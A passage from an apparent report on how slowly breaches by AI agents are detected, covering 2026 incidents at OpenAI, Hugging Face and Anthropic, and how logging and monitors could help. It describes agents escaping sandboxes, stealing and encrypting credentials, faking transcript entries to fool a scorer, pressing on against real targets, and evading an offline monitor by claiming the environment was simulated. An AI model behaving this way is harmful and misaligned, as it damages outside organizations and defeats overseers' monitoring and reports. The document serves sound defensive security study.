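The case gives mixed evidence on whether agents are detected because their failed attempts leave traces. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that most of the recorded actions failed. Hugging Face's defenses blocked one common type of attack repeatedly for several days. But Kaspersky points out that security systems often log blocked attempts as routine information, and nobody at Hugging Face followed up on the ones blocked there.

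The agents also hid some of what they took by compressing and encrypting stolen passwords before sending them through public websites. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and investigators found the rest after working out the key. The encryption probably delayed the count of stolen secrets more than it delayed the discovery of the attack.

In OpenAI's test, agents also tried to alter their own transcripts to deceive the scorer, which they believed would read them. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues checked, an agent had made it look as if it had run a different command, though always on a small scale. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, and it found little evidence that the agents tried to deceive human reviewers.

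### How two companies found the same breach

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose model was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attackers had taken any OpenAI data. Evidence that OpenAI's own agents were responsible was already in its logs and in files the agents had stored elsewhere.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual requests from accounts linked to Artifactory. The requests came from agents that were taking over parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure in a later test run. These agents had no part in the attack on Hugging Face, and the alert contained no sign of that attack.

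During the investigation, OpenAI found an account on another company's storage service where agents had been leaving files since 9 July. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face passwords among these files and contacted Hugging Face so it could cancel them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. Its evidence included the same storage account and the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server. OpenAI announced the connection on 21 July.

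This is a real example of the split evidence Chocron and colleagues describe, and it took one conversation to combine the two halves. OpenAI might not have started looking on 19 July if its agents hadn't attacked OpenAI again. But Hugging Face already had the address of the Artifactory server in its evidence, so it might have traced the attack to OpenAI on its own a little later.

### Lags in the OpenAI case

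The case includes several breaches, and the two companies noticed them at different times.

| Breach and who noticed it | Began | Recognized | Detection lag | Time until the company knew whose agents did it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's systems, noticed by Hugging Face | 11 July | By 13 July | About 2 days | 9 days |
| Hugging Face's systems, connected to its own agents by OpenAI | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days | 9 days |
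| First takeover of Artifactory, noticed by OpenAI | 26 June | 5 July | 9 days | 9 days or less |
| Second takeover of Artifactory, noticed by OpenAI | 13 July | 19 or 20 July | 6 to 7 days | 6 to 7 days |

OpenAI's responders knew on 27 June that ExploitGym agents were scanning the network, which gave them part of the attribution for the first takeover of Artifactory. But they didn't recognize until 5 July that someone had broken into Artifactory.

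Hugging Face's detection lag depends on which event counts as the start of the breach. The table uses the first confirmed leak of the company's internal settings. Hugging Face recognised the breach no later than the agents' final action on 13 July, about 58 hours after that leak. On 16 July the company wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". If the week began on Monday, the lag was at least 43 hours. Counting from the discovery of the users' access keys on 10 July would add almost a day. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's own reconstruction, which starts on 9 July and covers four and a half days, but the earliest actions took place on other companies' systems.

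Detection took two days, which is fast compared with Mandiant's median of about nine days for intrusions that organizations detected themselves. It was still much too slow to prevent the damage, because the agents gained administrator access in less than 13 hours.

OpenAI's alert on 19 July led to a much faster response, but responders only began stopping the test runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 stored passwords and keys, took full control of one of the underlying machines, and created a new administrator account. Earlier detection would have helped OpenAI only if someone could have stopped the runs faster.

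OpenAI's account of its alerts is also the only one available. Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI to study the agents' behavior, and their study did not cover how the company handled the incident. OpenAI admits that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner, which is easier to believe because it reflects poorly on the company.

### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic found three of its four incidents on 23 and 24 July, in a review prompted by OpenAI's announcement. In each, a Claude model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into an invented company's network and find a hidden piece of text. According to its instructions, the model had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises.

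In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the invented one. Each time, it eventually recognized that the company was real but carried on. Anthropic first reported that the model had copied passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In a later assessment, Anthropic added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

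Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious Python package, which 15 systems downloaded. One of those systems belonged to a security company that installs new packages to check them for malware. The model used passwords from that system to get into the company's database. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets, found one it could break into with well-known methods, and stopped when it determined that the target was unrelated to the exercise.

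Anthropic found a fourth incident in August while collecting transcripts for METR to review. The incident happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which broke into other organizations' systems after it couldn't abort its task. The July review had missed it. According to Anthropic's September assessment, the company had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access.

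| Incident | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | When Anthropic told the affected organizations | Whether they had noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and the research model | The earliest in April 2026 | 23 to 24 July | From 27 July | Two had not, and Anthropic had not yet reached the other by 30 July |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August | By September | Not published |

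Anthropic gives months rather than exact dates for these incidents, so the detection times are ranges. An incident in April took between 85 and 114 days to find, and the one in January took between 182 and 242 days. The low end of the January range is about the same as IBM's average of 183 days for breaches of all kinds. Anthropic had notified everyone affected by September.

Whether the malicious package was detected late depends on which event counts as the detection. PyPI removed the package quickly, which stopped new downloads, but the removal didn't reveal that the package came from an AI company's test or that the model had used stolen passwords to enter another company's database. Anthropic learned both facts from its transcripts.

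The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so a person or program watching live would have had some time to step in. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic says it monitored some high-risk tests live but usually had software check only a sample of transcripts afterward.

Understanding the incidents took longer than finding them, and an early public account of an incident can be wrong about the cause even when its dates are correct. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' training. By September, it had concluded instead that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

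### A search of 481 million transcripts

After the fourth incident was found, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, most of them unrelated to security tests. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, to Claude for a closer reading. The search found the four known incidents again and no others that were as serious.

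Finding all four incidents is fairly good evidence that Anthropic did not have many similar undiscovered cases. If the search could find only half of such incidents, it would have had about a 6% chance of finding all four. This calculation overstates the strength of the evidence, though, because Anthropic already knew what these incidents looked like when it designed the search. An unfamiliar kind of breach might have been harder to find.

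In six of the 141,006 runs in the July review, or about one in 23,500, the model broke into a real organization's systems. This rate doesn't apply to agents in general, because all six runs were exercises in which the model had been told to attack something. All six also came from one company and involved the same fault in its test environment.

Anthropic deliberately recreated the conditions in a simulated exercise with no legitimate solution. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. So the rate in the July review was probably low because few runs combined an open connection with a task the model couldn't complete as intended.

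### Incidents at other organizations

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported its own incident on 4 August. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's security tests. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose. As in Anthropic's tests, the model ran without its usual safeguards against cyberattacks.

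Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in August 2026, in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. The detection lag can't be calculated from these disclosure dates without the dates of the break-ins.

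Five organizations thus reported incidents within about two months, but some of the break-ins happened earlier. Anthropic's went back to January, and the company looked for them only because of OpenAI's announcement. A chart of incidents by publication date would show a sudden increase in the summer of 2026, partly because companies had started searching for them.

### Zero-days, open connections and exposed passwords

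Only some of these break-ins needed a zero-day vulnerability.

| Case | How the agents reached the internet | How they got into other organizations' systems |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Unknown flaws in Artifactory | Exposed access keys, unknown flaws in how Hugging Face processed datasets, and permissions that were too broad |
| OpenAI's agents and accounts on other services | Unknown flaws in Artifactory | Exposed passwords and an application without a login |
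| Anthropic's incidents disclosed in July | A connection left open by mistake | Weak passwords, well-known attack methods and a malicious package |
| The UK AI Security Institute's incident | Access given on purpose | Not described in Anthropic's account |

OpenAI's agents found several previously unknown flaws in Artifactory. Willison (2026) notes in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that JFrog's release notes for the fixed version credit OpenAI with eight CVEs. Like the flaw in MONAI Label, these weren't in agent software, but here the agents found and used them without being asked.

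The agents used zero-days to escape the sandbox and break into Hugging Face, but common mistakes let them go much further. A setup error had given one shared account administrator rights across several of Hugging Face's server groups, and the agents stole that account's password late on 11 July. noze considers this error more important at that moment than every zero-day in the attack.

Some of the later steps inside OpenAI didn't require an unknown flaw either. On 19 July, agents noticed that a machine was running a version of Linux with a recently published flaw, found the public attack code for it, and adapted the code to work on that machine. The flaw was an n-day, and updating the machine promptly would have prevented the attack.

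In the three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, its models didn't find or use any complex vulnerabilities, so the incidents are relevant to whether breaches are detected late but not to whether agents increase zero-days.

### Why the lags may not be typical

Two of the organizations in Anthropic's July report learned of the break-ins from Anthropic, up to 117 days after the earliest incident. The affected organizations could have gone much longer without noticing. Mandiant's median detection time for intrusions that an organization hears about from someone else is 25 days, so these agents' breaches appear to have gone unnoticed for unusually long.

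But the comparison isn't fair, because Mandiant's cases are ones that somebody noticed by ordinary means, while Anthropic found its incidents by searching the attacker's records. Investigators can't read most human attackers' records. If they could, they would surely find many weak-password break-ins that the victims never detected.

The agents also tended to get into poorly defended systems. The research model tried about 9,000 targets and used basic methods to get into one. An organization that leaves passwords on a public page probably doesn't watch its logs closely either. A person using the same methods would have found the same kind of victim and might have gone unnoticed for just as long. Hugging Face had better monitoring and recognized the attack on its systems within days.

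The victims' size and skill may therefore explain more of the difference than whether the attacker was an agent. Testing this would require comparing agent and human break-ins at organizations with similar monitoring. There are too few incidents for that comparison, and the published accounts contain few details about most of the victims.

The cases show that a well-resourced AI company can miss a break-in by its own model for six months or more, even while holding a complete record of it. A handful of incidents found by searching can't establish how often that happens among all the companies that run agents.

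### Closer to ordinary work

Most of these disclosed break-ins came from exercises that instructed a model to attack, with the usual safeguards turned off. None came from an agent doing a company's daily work. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise systems during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products. Anthropic considers this behavior unlikely when nobody has asked Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

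Some of the earlier incidents at OpenAI, however, happened during tasks that look more like office work. On 8 May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to several files on Google Drive. The task was effectively impossible because the agent had no internet access, so it tried to break through Artifactory to get the files. Another agent had to publish a post showing a particular time on a social media site that OpenAI ran for training. The site had no setting for the time, so the agent gave itself full control of the machine and used it to change the time.

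A few of these agents used other people's accounts. On 13 May, an agent that needed a missing file of protein data searched Hugging Face for it, using an access key that a user had accidentally made public. On 26 May, agents in another research run found six such keys and used them to create a repository on the site. These agents had some permitted internet access, so using the keys didn't require a zero-day.

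It is unclear how long the May cases went undetected. An internal team saw some forbidden internet access around 26 May, but OpenAI doesn't say when it learned that agents had used other people's keys. If nobody knew about the keys until the July investigation connected OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face, the 26 May case went undetected for at least 55 days. OpenAI published the details on 26 August, 92 days after that case. Hugging Face recognized the July attack in about two days, but there is no sign that it noticed the much smaller misuse of its users' accounts in May at the time.

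That difference may be a better guide to business use than the July attack. Hugging Face's attackers ran thousands of commands, many of which failed. An agent that uses a valid key to fetch a file leaves far less to notice, and the hypothetical sales agent that emails out customer records would leave even less. If a company has kept its agents' transcripts, it can search them for similar behavior, as Anthropic did.

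## Logging and monitoring what agents do

A company can search its agents' past runs only if it has kept a record of them. Anthropic had full transcripts, which allowed it to find its models' break-ins months after they happened. Without transcripts, investigators have to rely on logs from mail servers, databases and file stores, which usually show which account did something but not why.

### A file sent to the wrong Kim

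Suppose Dana, who works in a company's finance department, asks an office agent to send the payroll file to Kim at the auditors. The address book contains two Kims. The agent picks the one at a former supplier, and an outsider receives every employee's salary. The agent works through Dana's account, so the ordinary access logs contain two entries:

- 14:02:11: Dana's account opened the payroll file.
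- 14:02:40: Dana's account sent an email with an attachment to Kim's address at the supplier.

Both entries look normal because Dana often handles payroll and the company has emailed this supplier before. A good agent log would contain much more.

| Field | Entry in this case | Delay it shortens |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's identity | Office agent 7, with its model and software version | Attribution, because an agent and not Dana chose the address |
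| Operator | The IT team that runs the agent | Attribution, because investigators know whom to ask and who can stop the agent |
| Person it acts for | Dana | Recognition, because the company can ask Dana who should have received the file |
| Permissions | Can read finance files and email anyone | Recognition, because reviewers can start with agents able to send sensitive files outside |
| Inputs | Dana's request, which names the auditors | Recognition, because the request and the address don't match |
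| Tool calls and results | A search that returned two Kims, the opened file, the accepted email | Recognition and notice, because the company knows exactly what left and where it went |
| Time stamps | The time of each step | Attribution and notice, because investigators can match the steps to other logs and date the breach |

A program could find the mistake within seconds by comparing the request with the address. The ordinary logs don't record the request, so nobody could make this comparison from them. Logging the agent's identity would help less in finding the mistake, but it would save investigators from questioning Dana about an email Dana never wrote.

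The logged inputs have to include everything the model read, not only the employee's request. In the earlier example of a sales agent that leaked customer records, the crucial input was a stranger's email with hidden instructions. The log must also include results, because a tool call records only an attempt. If the mail server had rejected the message to the wrong Kim, there would have been no breach.

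An agent's permissions can change during a run, so the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies jointly recommend logging every change. According to OpenAI, its agents created two administrator accounts within 22 minutes of exploiting the Artifactory flaw on 26 June. An alert for each new account might have revealed the takeover within minutes instead of after nine days.

The agent must also be unable to change the log. The guidance recommends running agents in isolated areas where they can't write to logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it. The software around the model should write the log entries, because a model's own account of its work can be wrong.

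### Storing, searching, alerting and blocking

A complete log doesn't speed up detection if nobody reads it. A July notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) lists logging, alerts, live monitoring and ways to halt an agent as separate measures, and a company can have logging without the other three.

If Dana's company stores its logs without monitoring them, it learns of the mistake only when someone complains, perhaps two months later. The logs then make the investigation quick, but they don't shorten the delay in detection.

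Searching the stored logs on a schedule puts a rough limit on the lag. If the company searches every *T* days and each search has an independent chance *p* of catching the mistake, the average lag is

*T*/2 + *T*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

The first term is the average wait for the next search, and the second is the time lost to searches that miss. The average lag is 3.5 days if a weekly search always finds the mistake, and 10.5 days if it finds it half the time. But a company that repeats exactly the same search may miss the same mistake every time, for example if it searches only for malicious commands and the agent emailed a file.

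An alert during the run could reach someone within seconds. By then Kim would already have the file, though the company could ask Kim to delete it unread. Alerts are more useful when harm builds up over many steps, because stopping the agent prevents the later steps.

Blocking means checking an action before it happens. The company could hold the email until Dana confirms the address. This would prevent the breach but also delay every legitimate email that the check holds. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend human approval for actions where mistakes could do serious harm, such as sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. They add that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval, because the agent could approve its own mistakes.

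### Replaying Anthropic's incidents

After its models broke into real systems during security tests, Anthropic ran the transcripts through several monitors to see which would have caught the break-ins. It had built the newest monitors in August, after the first three incidents came to light. According to its August post, these monitors look for a model that aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape it, or unexpectedly gets internet access. They block the action before it runs, end the task and alert a person.

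Anthropic says these live blocking monitors caught the behavior reliably, but it doesn't give a percentage. The result is encouraging but not surprising, because Anthropic designed the monitors for this kind of behavior.

Anthropic also tested the classifiers that stop customers from using Claude Fable 5 for cyberattacks. They would have blocked all three incidents disclosed in July, but they reacted within the first 7,000 tokens (a few thousand words) of the instructions, probably because the instructions openly described an attack exercise. When Anthropic scored only the models' actions to remove this effect, each classifier still flagged more than 40% of the turns in every transcript, and one flagged turn is enough to end a session. Many of the flagged turns came before the model reached the internet, while it was still doing the exercise as intended. Anthropic doesn't use these classifiers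 in security tests because they flag so much.

Two other monitors had more mixed results. One is auto mode, a feature of Claude Code that checks each action the agent proposes unless the user has already allowed it. If auto mode denies an action, the agent receives the reason and can try something else. The other is an offline monitor that reads transcripts after the actions have happened. It uses Claude Opus 4.8 for a first reading, followed by a filter.

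| Incident | Actions that auto mode would have denied | Offline monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 publishes a malicious package | 66% | Would probably have missed it, with about 1% of actions flagged |
| Opus 4.7 attacks a company with a similar name | 55% | Would have caught it, with about 50% of the attack's actions flagged |
| Research model breaks into an unrelated system | 7% | Would have caught it, because the model described the harm |

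The offline monitor missed the Mythos 5 case because it treated the model's reasoning as true. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, so the monitor classified the model's actions as allowed. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and gave the monitor only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the share of actions it flagged rose from about 1% to about 50%.

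Hiding the reasoning from a monitor isn't always better, though. The monitor caught the research model only because the model's reasoning mentioned the harm it had caused, and the monitor flagged none of the tool calls or results. A company could run one monitor with the reasoning and another without it, and investigate when either raises an alarm. The joint guidance similarly recommends several independent monitors, and alerts when an agent's stated intentions don't match its behavior.

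Auto mode probably denied so few of the research model's actions because the run looked like an ordinary security exercise, and Anthropic had told the monitor not to block those. A 7% denial rate could still be useful for raising an alert. If each of 50 harmful actions had an independent 7% chance of denial, auto mode would deny at least one of them 97% of the time. But auto mode asks the user to step in only after three denials in a row, which would happen in about 1.5% of such runs, so most of the harmful actions would go ahead.

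An agent may also look for another way to proceed after a denial. In a few experiments, Anthropic restarted the models from the point where auto mode would have stopped them. Mythos 5 often tried a similar action, which auto mode also denied. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company and went back to gathering information.

### OpenAI's tests and plans

OpenAI tested auto-review, a safeguard in its coding product Codex, on runs from the attack on Hugging Face. Auto-review uses a second model to check any tool call that needs extra permissions, and that model can block the call or prompt the user to confirm it. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested.

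OpenAI also monitors its models' reasoning, but before the attack it had concentrated on internal coding agents rather than research runs. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Staff would then have had enough time to stop the runs if they had decided to. In June, however, staff investigated an alert about an earlier run of the same test and let the run continue.

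OpenAI's plans therefore cover the response as well as the monitoring. The company wants to monitor every workload in which a model can use tools, and to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something concerning. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes of a page that the alert is a false alarm. It is also working on ending test runs automatically when nobody answers.

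If both limits hold, staff would pause a dangerous run within about an hour of the monitor finding it, compared with five and a half hours on 19 July. An hour would have been fast enough to interrupt the attack on Hugging Face, in which the agents took most of 13 hours to gain administrator access. It would be too slow to stop an agent that can copy a whole database in 12 minutes, so the fastest kinds of harm still need to be blocked.

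OpenAI is also adding decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them, and automated tests that check whether its controls still work. Decoys can help when an agent's activity looks normal, because no legitimate task should involve them. But they would not catch an agent like Dana's, which used only the address book, the payroll file and the mail server.

Both companies ran these tests on their own incidents after the fact. They already knew the transcripts contained break-ins, and Anthropic's newest monitors were designed using those break-ins as examples. The results are good evidence that monitors can recognize this behavior once someone knows to look for it. They are weaker evidence that monitors would catch unfamiliar breaches, and they don't include how often the same monitors would interrupt harmless office work.

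### Reading the logs at Hugging Face

After its AI-based detection system exposed the July attack, Hugging Face gave the attackers' action log to analysis agents. Hugging Face says that within hours the agents rebuilt the timeline, extracted traces that could reveal the same attackers elsewhere, listed the passwords and keys involved, and separated real damage from decoy activity. The list was especially urgent because an attacker can keep using a stolen key until someone cancels it.

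The safeguards on commercial models had blocked this work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download, on its own machines. This also kept the attackers' data and the stolen passwords inside the company.

Hugging Face recommends choosing and testing such a model before an incident. A small company may not have the hardware to run one and would need to arrange help in advance. It could also ask its AI provider beforehand whether investigators can get an exemption from the safeguards. Strict safeguards like the ones that would have ended Anthropic's runs are useful against attackers, but they can also block investigators, who have to submit much of the same material.

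### Shared formats and agent identifiers

Investigators can combine logs more easily if different companies record the same things in the same way. According to a May 2026 working draft at the IETF, which develops internet standards, existing audit tools often record separate events but not who delegated a task, what the user wanted or how permissions changed. The draft proposes passing this context along with the task. If Dana's office agent asked a second agent to send the email, the second agent's log would then link to Dana's request.

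*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common log format with required fields for the agent's identity, the type of action, its outcome and a level of trust. To make changes to old entries easier to detect, each entry also includes a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the entry before it. If someone later changes entry 12, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 13.

Someone who controls the whole log can get around this protection by changing entry 12 and recalculating every later fingerprint. They can also delete the last few entries without breaking the chain. Keeping a copy of the latest fingerprint at another company would reveal both changes, but fingerprints can't reveal an action that the software never logged.

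The draft *SCITT AI Agent Execution* (Emirdag, 2026) proposes that an independent party hold the evidence of what an agent did, because a company can alter logs it controls. This would mostly help regulators, courts and insurers that don't want to rely on the company's word. A company that wants to find a breach quickly would gain more from reading its own logs.

These drafts are proposals that the IETF has not adopted as standards. More formal standards work is further along. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes common requirements for recording events in AI systems and a model for organizing the information. Smith (2026) reports in *Two standards, one architecture* that it had reached its final draft by June. A related European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), includes requirements for deciding which events to log and was out for public comment.

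A shared format is less useful if the agent field contains an employee's name. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving each agent its own identity with its own cryptographic keys. The company would keep a registry of approved agents, regularly compare it with the agents running, and refuse access to any that aren't registered. The comparison could also reveal agents that employees set up without telling anyone. Many companies' agents still use shared accounts.

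The US standards agency NIST has proposed a project on identifying agents and controlling their access. ExecutiveGov reports that the project would apply existing identity standards to agents that use tools. NIST also asked for ideas on auditing agents and on non-repudiation, which is proof of an action that the responsible party can't later deny. It took comments until 2 April 2026. The law firm Pillsbury writes that the project may lead to a public demonstration.

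### Guidance and legal duties

The May 2026 joint guidance from cyber agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance is not legally binding. Besides the measures already described, it recommends automatically reducing an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly and comparing agents' own reports with system logs. A company with a small security team probably can't do everything on the list. For faster detection, separate identities and logs the agent can't change are good places to start, because searches and alerts depend on them.

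The Digital Transformation Agency's *Monitor*, part of an Australian government standard, requires government agencies to monitor each AI agent continuously. For example, it recommends that staff closely watch an agent that isn't allowed to delete emails, audit logs or datasets, to make sure it doesn't.

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act will require AI systems that the EU considers high-risk, such as ones that screen job applicants, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. For certain systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, the records must at least include details such as the start and end of each use and the people who checked the results. For other systems, the article doesn't list required fields, such as tool calls or the person an agent acts for, so the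 draft standards could have a large influence on what companies record.

*Article 19* of the EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* explains that organizations using these systems must keep the logs they control for the same minimum period and monitor how the systems operate.

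IBM's average time to identify a breach is 183 days, or about six months, so a company that kept logs only for the six-month minimum would be deleting the first entries from an average breach around the time it noticed the breach. Anthropic might have lost the transcripts of its January incident before searching them if it had deleted them after six months.

These duties don't apply yet. Those for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union nine days earlier, postponed them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. An ordinary office agent like Dana's probably wouldn't count as high-risk, so a company could comply with the law and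 still have no useful record of the misdirected file.

### Volume, false alarms and privacy

Agent logs grow quickly because a model often receives the whole conversation again at each step. Suppose each step of a 100-step task adds 10 kilobytes of text. Storing only the new text takes 1 megabyte. Storing the model's full input at every step takes 10 kilobytes × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or about 50 megabytes, nearly all of it repeated. The joint guidance recommends storage-efficient logging for this reason. A monitor that rereads the full input before each action would also process the same text repeatedly, and the company would pay for the computing time on every task.

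False alarms take up staff time. Suppose a company's agents make 20,000 tool calls a day and a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of them. That is 20 false alarms a day, or 600 a month. Checking them at ten minutes each would take 100 hours a month, perhaps to find one real breach. A second monitor could reject most of the false alarms, but it could also reject the correct alarm. Anthropic found that human reviewers had also sometimes dismissed correct warnings, in their case about flawed training tasks, as false alarms.

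If developers penalize a model during training whenever a monitor flags it, the model may learn to evade the monitor rather than stop behaving badly. Anthropic therefore built a modified version of its blocking monitor for training runs. Models also don't always write down their reasoning, and monitors that depend on it may become less useful as models solve harder problems without writing it down.

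A detailed log is also a privacy risk. The log of Dana's request might contain the whole payroll file, so someone who broke into the log could steal the salary data without accessing the finance system. Logs can also contain passwords and private conversations between employees and their agents. Companies can reduce the risk by removing passwords, restricting who can read the logs and storing a file's name and fingerprint instead of its contents. But an investigator might need the contents to work out whose data leaked. Keeping logs for longer helps a company find old breaches, but it also gives a thief more data to steal.

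The EU's storage duty covers only the logs that each organization controls, so records can still be split among several firms. To get the records held by the agent's supplier and the model's provider, Dana's employer will need a contract that gives it quick access, ideally before the shortest storage period ends.

### More known breaches at first

A company that improves its logging will probably find more breaches, even if its agents are as safe as before. Suppose its agents cause ten breaches a year and it has been finding two of them, after 20 days on average. It has kept the transcripts from the past two years but never searched them, and they contain the 16 breaches it missed. At the start of the third year, it searches these transcripts and finds eight of the 16 breaches. It also begins searching new transcripts every few days, which catches eight of that year's ten breaches after an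 average of 5 days.

| Year | Breaches that happen | Breaches found | Average detection lag of those found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each year before the change | 10 | 2 | 20 days |
| First year of searching | 10 | 16 | 185 days |
| Second year of searching | 10 | 8 | 5 days |

In the first year, the company finds eight times as many breaches as before. The average lag also jumps, because the eight old breaches are about a year old on average when the company finds them. Detection has improved and the number of breaches that occur hasn't changed, but someone comparing the first two rows might conclude that the agents had become more dangerous and the security team slower.

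This kind of effect probably explains part of the burst of incidents that AI developers disclosed in the summer of 2026. To judge whether detection is improving, a company could count old and new breaches separately, and allow time for slow discoveries before averaging the detection times of the new ones.
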